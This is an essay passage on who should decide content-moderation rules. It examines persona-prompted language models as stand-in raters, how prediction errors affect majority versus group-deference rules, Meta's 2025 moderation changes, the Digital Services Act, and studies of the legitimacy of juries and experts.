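A developer who lacks raters from G can ask a language model to answer as if it were a member of G, a technique called persona prompting. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) reports good results from using it to identify hate speech against six minority groups. With short personas, Gemini 2.0 Flash was more accurate when it played a member of the targeted group than when it played an outsider. In one comparison, a White persona missed 44% of the hate speech. With longer, more detailed personas, playing a member of the targeted group gave an advantage for most of the groups.

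That is useful for finding hate speech, but accuracy at this task doesn't show that the personas judge posts as the group would. A persona that flagged every slur might score well on such a test and still remove post B, which most of G would keep.

Other experiments found that personas reduce groups to stereotypes. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compares how five language models describe themselves when playing people from different groups. Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas gave answers that varied less in meaning and used more "marked" words, which set a group's descriptions apart from other people's. Up to 10.5% of the Hispanic personas' self-descriptions were in a language other than English, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial group. The models described people rather than rating posts, so these results don't show how a simulated vote would differ from a real one.

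Tests against real ratings have given mixed results. Xu and colleagues found that simulated judgements matched human ones "moderately well". When Cai and Zafarani gave three small language models a rater's demographic details, the models' predictions got worse in five of six tests. In one, ROC AUC fell from 0.547 to 0.466, which is worse than guessing. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current models may do better. Lowmanstone and colleagues tried using language models to predict ratings in early experiments, but stopped because it cost too much and worked no better than other methods.

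Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that language models' judgements vary less than people's. This would undermine the safeguard of deferring to a group only when two-thirds of it agree. Suppose G's real members divide 55 to 45 over a post, but its simulated members divide 90 to 10. The simulated split would meet the two-thirds threshold, so the platform would defer to G even though its real members fall short of it.

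### How one error affects each rule

Suppose 80% of G would remove post A, but a model predicts only 45%, and it correctly predicts 30% for everyone else. Full deference would remove the post under the true figure but keeps it under the predicted one. Majority rule keeps it either way, because the error lowers the estimated share for the whole population from the true 35% to 0.10 × 45 + 0.90 × 30 = 31.5%, and both figures are below half.

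An error in the prediction for a group matters in proportion to the weight the rule gives that group. The table shows how large the error would have to be to change the verdict on post A, if the prediction for the other group is correct.

| Rule | Correct verdict | Error about G | Error about everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the population | Keep | No error is large enough | 17 points too high |
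| Half the weight to G | Remove | 10 points too low | 10 points too low |
| Full deference to G | Remove | 30 points too low | No effect |
| Removal needs a majority in both groups | Keep | No error is large enough | 20 points too high |

Majority rule isn't generally more reliable, because it depends heavily on predictions about people outside G, although the model has nine times as many possible raters to learn from in that group. Giving G half the weight is the most fragile rule here, even though it looks like a moderate compromise. It removes post A with an expected vote of only 55%, so a small error in the predictions for either group can reverse the decision.

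The direction of the error matters too. Gordon and colleagues warn that a model which learns about one group partly from others can rely too heavily on those others, especially when it has little data on the group. Its predictions for G would then drift towards everyone else's opinion. On post A, where the two groups are 50 points apart, drifting a fifth of the way towards the outsiders is enough to change the verdict if G has half the weight, and three-fifths is enough under full deference. The post would stay up, as it would have under majority rule, but the platform would believe that it had followed G's wishes.

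### Checking a predicted group verdict

Gordon and colleagues recommend reporting a model's accuracy separately for each group. That is a sensible start, but a good average for a group could still hide the drift. In *ModelCitizens*, a program that copied the outsiders' labels would match the in-group's on 72.5% of posts. It would be wrong on every post where the two groups disagreed, and those are the only posts where deferring to the in-group could change the answer.

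A platform should instead test its model on posts about G where G's members and other people disagree. It should ask members of G who weren't in the training data whether each post should come down, not whether it is toxic. It should also record whether the model's errors lean towards the majority's view.

Three members per post are too few to establish a group's majority answer. If a group divides 70 to 30, a random panel of three gives the minority's answer about 22% of the time, compared with about 5% for a panel of 15. The number of posts also matters. If the model matches the group on 80 of 100 disputed posts, its true agreement rate on such posts probably lies between about 72% and 88%.

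The platform can then use the test to decide when to act without asking anyone. Suppose the predicted shares for G are within 20 points of the real shares on nine out of ten disputed posts. The platform could act on predictions above 70% or below 30%, and ask members of G about the rest. With a correct prediction of 80%, it would remove post A automatically. With the mistaken prediction of 45%, it would ask members of G, most of whom would vote to remove the post.

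## Who is entitled to set the rule

Even when a model accurately predicts group G's judgements, somebody has to decide whether G's members should settle what happens to post A, or whether the platform may act on a prediction above 70% without asking them. Setting that rule is a separate job from judging the post. A member of G may know exactly how much post A hurts, but that knowledge doesn't determine how much her vote should count against other people's.

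In practice, the jobs of setting rules and judging cases overlap. In April 2025 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, ruled on two posts that showed South Africa's apartheid-era flag. According to the Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the posts broke a Meta rule on hateful ideologies, but a majority of members voted to keep them up because removal would not have been the least intrusive way to address the harm. In deciding these two cases, the majority placed a human rights standard above the written rule.

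Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, distinguish perceived legitimacy, which a survey can measure, from normative legitimacy, which is whether a decision-maker is in fact entitled to decide, whatever people think. Users may accept a rule because they have never thought about it, or reject a fair one because it once went against them.

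### Meta's change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, announced that the company would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content". He acknowledged that Meta would catch less harmful material, but said it would also take down fewer innocent people's posts, according to the transcript in *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* (Hendrix, 2025).

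The filters would screen only for illegal content and severe violations. Meta would act on milder violations only after a user reported the post. It would also replace its fact-checkers in the United States with a system of notes like X's, and drop several restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender.

Zuckerberg gave no figures for the old or new confidence levels, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a filter's estimates are accurate and the platform raises its removal threshold from 60% to 90%. Under the formula for setting thresholds, a threshold of t implies that a wrongful removal is t/(1 − t) times as bad as a miss. That ratio is 1.5 at 60% and 9 at 90%. Changing this one setting therefore makes a wrongful removal count six times as much as before, relative to a miss.

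The new rules on immigration and gender had a different justification. Zuckerberg called the old restrictions "out of touch with mainstream discourse", and Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that people should be able to say on Facebook whatever they can say on television or in Congress. Both appealed to a kind of majority standard, though neither mentioned asking users. The standard was also largely American, while the Oversight Board says 95% of Meta's users live outside the United States.

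When a television host asked Kaplan whether the changes came from Zuckerberg or the public, he replied that there was "no question" that what happens at Meta comes from "Mark". He also said that four years of political pressure had pushed the company towards more moderation and that the incoming president made a difference. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* likewise notes that Zuckerberg had set the policies, not the moderation teams that Meta was moving to Texas to calm fears of Californian bias.

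The Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and for not telling the public what human rights checks, if any, it had carried out beforehand. It asked Meta to assess how the new policy would affect LGBTQIA+ people and immigrants, among others, and to report on its progress every six months. It also wanted to know whether cutting back automated detection would do more damage in countries at war or in crisis.

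These were recommendations. The Board can overturn Meta's decision on a single post, but as Pan and colleagues note, it has no authority to set policy. Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* adds that Meta funds the Board, although the Board operates independently.

The higher confidence requirement will probably both help and harm a group like G. In one case that the Board decided that day, which closely resembles post B, Meta had removed a drag artist's video for a slur that the artist used about themselves, which Meta's own policy allows. EFF (2025), a digital rights organisation, welcomed the admission that automated flagging makes mistakes, and pointed to reports that some of these mistakes had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. More cautious filters should make fewer such mistakes, but they should also leave up more posts like A, and members of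 G will now have to find and report the milder ones themselves.

### The developer

Gordon and colleagues let the practitioner who builds or deploys the classifier choose the jury, and hold that person responsible for choosing it openly. A practical argument for this is that a classifier can't run without a threshold or a jury composition, so the developer has to face the question anyway. Another is that critics can hold a named developer to account.

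But a person can be responsible for a choice without having the right to make it alone. An engineer is responsible for the safety of a bridge, for example, but the town decides whether to build it. Knowing how a model predicts ratings gives a developer no special insight into whether a member of G should count nine times as much as another user. Many developers don't work for the platform concerned. Coral Project's default cut-off, for instance, applied on sites that must have had very different readers.

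Developers have a better claim to make the technical choices that follow from a rule someone else has set. If a platform has decided to defer to G only when two-thirds of G's members agree, the developer is the right person to decide how many members the platform must ask to find out whether they do.

### The platform's owner

In *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, Inserra (2025), a fellow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes it as obvious that Meta should be free to moderate its platform as it sees fit. The owner pays for the service and loses users and advertisers if moderation goes badly. Leaving the rule to owners also allows variety. One platform can remove a post that another keeps, and people can choose between them, whereas a single public rule would bind everyone.

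The option to leave a platform is less useful when all of a user's friends and customers are on it. If post A spreads a rumour about members of G, neither leaving nor filtering protects them, because other users can still read the post.

An owner's freedom to set the rule is also only a freedom from interference. It may well mean that no government should stop Zuckerberg from raising a threshold, but it doesn't make the new threshold fair to G. Users also can't count on the current rule, since one person can change it in a day, partly because a new president has been elected.

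### The community and its moderators

A smaller community can claim to know its own members. *Examining the Impact of Digital Jury Moderation* (Micek and Solovey, 2024) describes Reddit's volunteer moderators as largely autonomous and usually active in the communities they run. Such moderators can tell whether a reclaimed slur is a regular's joke or a stranger's attack. They have also used their powers to protect women, LGBTQ+ people and ethnic minorities from organised hostility. Members who dislike the rule can start another community more easily than they could start a platform like Facebook.

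Even when a community is said to set its own rules, very few people may decide them. On Reddit, only a community's moderators can write and enforce its rules, and long-serving moderators can dismiss colleagues or ban users even if nobody else agrees. Micek and Solovey cite a study of Reddit in which moderators gave no explanation for 69% of the removals examined.

Elections would make moderators more accountable to members, but not to the outsiders whom members write about. In a forum with nobody from G, 70% of members would keep post A, so a perfectly democratic vote would keep it up. A community has a strong claim to decide whether to allow film spoilers, since only its members suffer from them. Its claim weakens the more a post affects people who have no vote there.

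### The affected groups

The people a rule affects could ask to write it themselves. Members of a group targeted by slurs have seen earlier rules fail, and can warn a drafter that a ban on slurs will silence the people it is meant to protect. The Oversight Board relied partly on this idea when it criticised Meta, reminding the company of its public commitment to consult the people its policies affect.

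A rule has to be general, unlike a judgement about a single post. If G may decide how to judge every post about G, other groups may do the same for posts about themselves, including a group whose members regularly attack G and want to stop G from replying. This gives G a reason to accept limits on deference. G also has no better claim than anyone else to write the rule, because it will govern posts about every group.

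Somebody must also decide what counts as a group. Religious minorities clearly qualify, but police officers, landlords and members of a political party can also say that posts harm them. A group that judged its own eligibility would decide in its own favour. Affected groups therefore have a strong claim to help draft the rule and to challenge the result, but a weaker claim to the final word.

### A representative panel of the public

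A platform could instead pay a random sample of the public to spend several days hearing evidence and then set the rule. Such a panel comes closest to what Coyne means by raters with authority. Its members would have no product to sell, and most would have no posts of their own at stake. They might also be fairer to minorities than if they voted on posts one at a time, because a rule will apply to thousands of future posts, including some about their own groups.

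None of this guarantees G much influence. A random panel of 30 would include three members of G on average, and about 4% of such panels would include none. The other 27 could listen to those three and still choose majority rule. The panel's organisers can also steer the result by choosing which experts it hears and which options it votes on.

The largest user juries so far judge posts rather than write rules. Caixin Global's *How Millions of Douyin Users Decide What Stays and What Disappears* (2025) reports that 5.96 million people take part in a scheme to decide whether videos on Douyin, the Chinese video app, should be recommended. Participants are often unsure whether a video is credible, and the company gives them little guidance on checking.

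Yu (2025) interviewed 15 such jurors from Douyin and from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service. The jurors voted without seeing one another's votes. Civic duty motivated them, but the work had also become a form of entertainment, or a small task done in the hope of a later reward. Yu considers the system's democratic legitimacy limited because the system copies the form of a jury trial but leaves out important steps such as deliberation. Fifteen interviews can't show how common each motive is among millions of jurors, but the lack of deliberation is part of the system's design and doesn't depend on who was interviewed.

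On Weibo, jurors may have had less power than their title suggests. In *Unveiling Strategic Governance and User Dynamics in Weibo's Community-driven Content Moderation System*, Zhao and Hu (2025) found that the company used the jurors' votes to endorse its own final decisions. The votes were usually one-sided, which may mean that most cases were easy. But if the company has the last word, it can blame the jurors for unpopular decisions, the shifting of responsibility that Coyne warns about. The jurors' notes giving their reasons also showed that their motivation was fading.

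Who sits on a jury may affect how people respond to its verdict. *The Effects and Non-Effects of Social Sanctions* uses the fact that some Weibo cases happened to go to more lenient jurors than others. On average, reported users' use of offensive terms fell sharply but briefly after jurors voted against them. The researchers found no such drop among women sanctioned by largely male committees. They link this to earlier evidence that people respond less to punishment from outside their own group, although their data record what the women posted, not whether they thought the verdict was fair.

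### The legislature

Voters can remove a legislature, but not a developer or a platform's owner. A legislature's laws bind every platform at once, and it represents people who have no account but still suffer from what others post.

Letting the government choose between majority rule and deference would have two serious drawbacks. It could define harmful speech to include criticism of itself. And a legislature decides by majority, so G may be a permanent minority there too.

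The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) shows how far a legislature can regulate moderation without deciding whose judgement prevails. Article 14 requires platforms to explain in clear language what they restrict and which policies, procedures and tools, including algorithms, they use to moderate. They must apply their restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to the rights of everyone involved. Article 17 requires them to give users whose posts they restrict a statement of reasons that includes the facts behind the decision, the law or term that the post broke, and any use of automation.

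The author then has at least six months to complain to the platform under Article 20. Someone who reported a post as illegal can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which the platform may not make by automated means alone. Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform. Small companies are exempt from both articles. A large platform could therefore use a predicted jury to remove post B, but it could not decide the author's complaint with another predicted jury alone.

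Who defines harm depends on whether the post is legal. Article 3 of the Digital Services Act defines illegal content as whatever breaks the law of the European Union or of a member state, which leaves the definition to legislatures and courts. Verfassungsblog (2024) points out that this does not settle which country's law applies when they differ, as they do on libel and abortion. For lawful posts, the platform writes its own terms. The Act sets no threshold and guarantees no group a role in the decision. A recital, which explains the law but imposes no duties, recommends that very large platforms involve representatives of the groups they may affect when they assess risks, where appropriate.

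If posts A and B are both lawful, a platform could probably comply whether it followed the majority or deferred to G, as long as it described its method and respected users' rights. It is less clear how much detail the description needs. A platform that told users it relies on "automated predictions of community judgement" would have named the tool, but users wouldn't know that G held six of the twelve seats.

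### Whom Americans would accept

The best evidence on perceived legitimacy comes from Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*. In July and August 2023 they surveyed 3,000 people chosen to match the US population. Each participant read descriptions of 20 "juries" that would decide whether a social media company should label something "harmfully misleading". Participants rated each jury on five questions using a seven-point scale, including whether it should have the authority to make these decisions.

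The researchers told participants to suppose that they disagreed with the jury's decision. This is a harder test of whether people accept an authority, because they readily accept one that agrees with them. The table gives the average ratings implied by the researchers' model. The lay juries had three members who had taken no test, and neither they nor the experts conferred.

| Decision-maker | Average legitimacy (1 to 7) |
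|---|---|
| Experts on the subject | 4.2 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Professional journalists | 3.7 |
| Politically balanced lay jury | 3.6 |
| Nationally representative lay jury | 3.4 |
| Jury of the platform's users | 3.2 |
| Computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| Head of the company | 2.8 |
| Coin flip | 2.8 |

Participants rated the head of the company no higher than a coin flip. They rated lay juries more highly when the jury had 30 members instead of three, when its members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and when they could discuss the case. Increasing the jury from 30 members to 3,000 made no further difference. With all three improvements, a nationally representative jury of 30 scored 4.2, level with experts who did not confer.

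Letting the experts confer raised their rating to 4.3, slightly above the best lay juries. But in side-by-side comparisons of two juries, participants picked the improved representative jury 68% of the time, the improved balanced jury 67% and the conferring experts 66%, which is practically a tie.

Republicans rated the highest-ranked lay juries above the highest-ranked expert panels, Democrats did the opposite, and independents rated them about equally. Even the leading options scored close to 4, the middle of the scale, so participants seem to have tolerated these decision-makers more than they approved of them.

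In an earlier study of actual verdicts, Pan and colleagues collected 58 Facebook posts, asked 56 people whether each should come down, and aimed to keep the posts that divided opinion most. They then showed 93 US Facebook users four decisions each, attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. The researchers had assigned both the decision and the decision-maker at random.

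On a legitimacy scale spanning 20 points, experts scored 1.8 points above algorithms and 1.7 above juries. Experts scored 1.0 above contractors, but the sample was so small that this gap could be due to chance. Juries and algorithms were only 0.13 points apart, far too little to support Micek and Solovey's statement that Pan and colleagues found users consider juries more legitimate than algorithms.

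When asked which process was the most impartial, 51% of participants named the algorithm and 28% named the experts. Yet 34% named the algorithm as the least trustworthy, about as many as named the contractors. Participants wrote that an algorithm has no agenda but misses context, and that a programmer may have built a bias into it. Thirty percent worried that jury members would impose their own views.

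Whether participants agreed with a decision mattered far more than who had made it. Moving from full disagreement to full agreement raised the rating by about 7.4 points, roughly four times the gap between experts and juries. This gives a platform that wants acceptance a reason to follow the majority. Suppose 65% of users strongly favour keeping post A and 35% strongly favour removing it. The average rating would be about 7.4 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 2.2 points higher if the platform kept the post than if it removed it. That is more than the platform would gain by replacing its jury with experts, but the users who disagreed would include most of G.

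### People who served on a jury

Micek and Solovey recruited politically engaged Reddit users as jurors and gave liberals and conservatives separate sets of real political posts. The jurors discussed each case in an online chat and had to reach a unanimous verdict. Other participants then spent two weeks reading feeds that either these juries or Reddit's moderators had filtered.

Liberal and conservative jurors both thought the process was fair, respected their individual voices and reached satisfactory results, but conservatives were less likely than liberals to see it as a legitimate use of a platform's power. This suggests that improving the procedure may not win over people who object to moderation in general. Because the researchers separated the two groups, their results don't show how conservatives would respond to a verdict from a mostly liberal jury.

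The people who read the feeds felt much the same about the content whichever system had filtered it. Micek and Solovey take this as a sign that either system would be acceptable. It may also mean that readers rarely notice moderation, since they don't see the posts it removes.

### Acceptance is not entitlement

None of these three studies asked about predicted jurors chosen by a developer. The moderators in the jury-learning study answered questions about legitimacy, but only for an imaginary platform. Martel and colleagues' ratings for lay juries may not apply to predicted ones, because discussion was one of the features that raised the ratings and predicted jurors can't discuss a case.

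All three studies were also about judging posts. Pan and colleagues deliberately excluded policy writing, and Martel and colleagues asked only about labels for misleading content on private platforms. Subject experts are a natural choice for checking a medical claim, but it is much less obvious who would be an expert on whether G's objections to post A should outweigh everyone else's wishes. Pan and colleagues recommend that a public, independent expert panel draft moderation guidelines, which is reasonable, but their experiment didn't test it.

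Even a perfect survey would not settle who is entitled to set the rule, because an average can hide the people who have most reason to object. If G made up 10% of respondents and rated a decision-maker 1 out of 7, while everyone else rated it 5, the average would be 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, higher than any option scored in the survey of 3,000 Americans. The decision-maker could get that score while ruling against G every time.

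Acceptance still matters, because a platform whose users reject its authority will face constant evasion and appeals, however sound its rule. Pan and colleagues recall that Americans quickly complied when the Supreme Court decided the contested 2000 presidential election, and attribute this to the court's standing. Reporting the ratings separately for G would also give the platform information that the average hides.

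### Choosing who chooses

Suppose a platform asks a representative panel to choose between majority rule and deference to G. The panel needs its own voting rule to make that choice. Someone has to choose that rule, and someone has to choose that person. If each choice requires an earlier authorised choice, the chain never ends, and every candidate's claim to set the rule looks arbitrary.

The chain of choosers matters only when different choosers would reach different results. Majority rule, a jury with any number of seats for G and full deference would all keep post C, so nobody needs to settle who picks among them. On post A the rules give different results, and nobody can find by argument a first chooser whom everyone already recognises. A platform can still start with an imperfect rule and make it easier to justify by publishing it, letting people contest it, revising it and seeking their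 consent.

Publishing the rule means stating the threshold or the jury seats, who chose them and why. Zuckerberg announced the direction of Meta's change but gave no number, so outsiders could not work out how Meta weighed wrongful removals against misses. Full disclosure makes the rule easier to evade, because people who know the exact threshold can test versions of a post until one stays just below it. Publication also doesn't stop a powerful owner from openly choosing a bad rule.

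People who lose under the rule need some way to contest it. The appeals in the Digital Services Act mostly help someone who thinks a platform has misapplied its terms. If the terms say that the majority decides, a member of G who complains about post A may be told only that the platform followed them correctly. The Oversight Board went further when it set aside Meta's rule in the flag case, but it depends on Meta to change the rule for everyone else. Someone must also appoint the appeal body, which brings back the regress. The regress does less harm if nobody has final authority over everything, for instance if the platform writes the rule, an outside body can send it back, and the platform has no say in who sits on that body.

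An imperfect first rule is easier to defend if it can be revised, since a rule that lasts six months can do less damage than a permanent one. But it matters who can start a revision. Zuckerberg could revise Meta's rules overnight, while the people affected by them could only protest. If changing the rule takes a majority of users, a group that is always outnumbered can lose on every post about itself and in every vote on reform. A platform could avoid this by automatically reviewing the rule whenever most of a group has lost on, say, more than half of the disputed posts about that group. Under majority rule, posts A and B would both count towards G's total.

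Consent would end the regress if everyone gave it, since people can hardly complain about a rule they have freely agreed to. Members of G and other users might disagree about post B and still accept that the group a slur targets should decide whether people may reclaim it. Clicking "I agree" on a platform's terms is poor evidence of consent, because users can't negotiate the terms or know what a later owner will do with them, and members of G without an account haven't agreed to them at all. A forum of 200 people could put a new rule to all its members before it took effect, and anyone who objected could easily leave. On a platform the size of Facebook, some users will always refuse, and the platform will apply the rule to them anyway.
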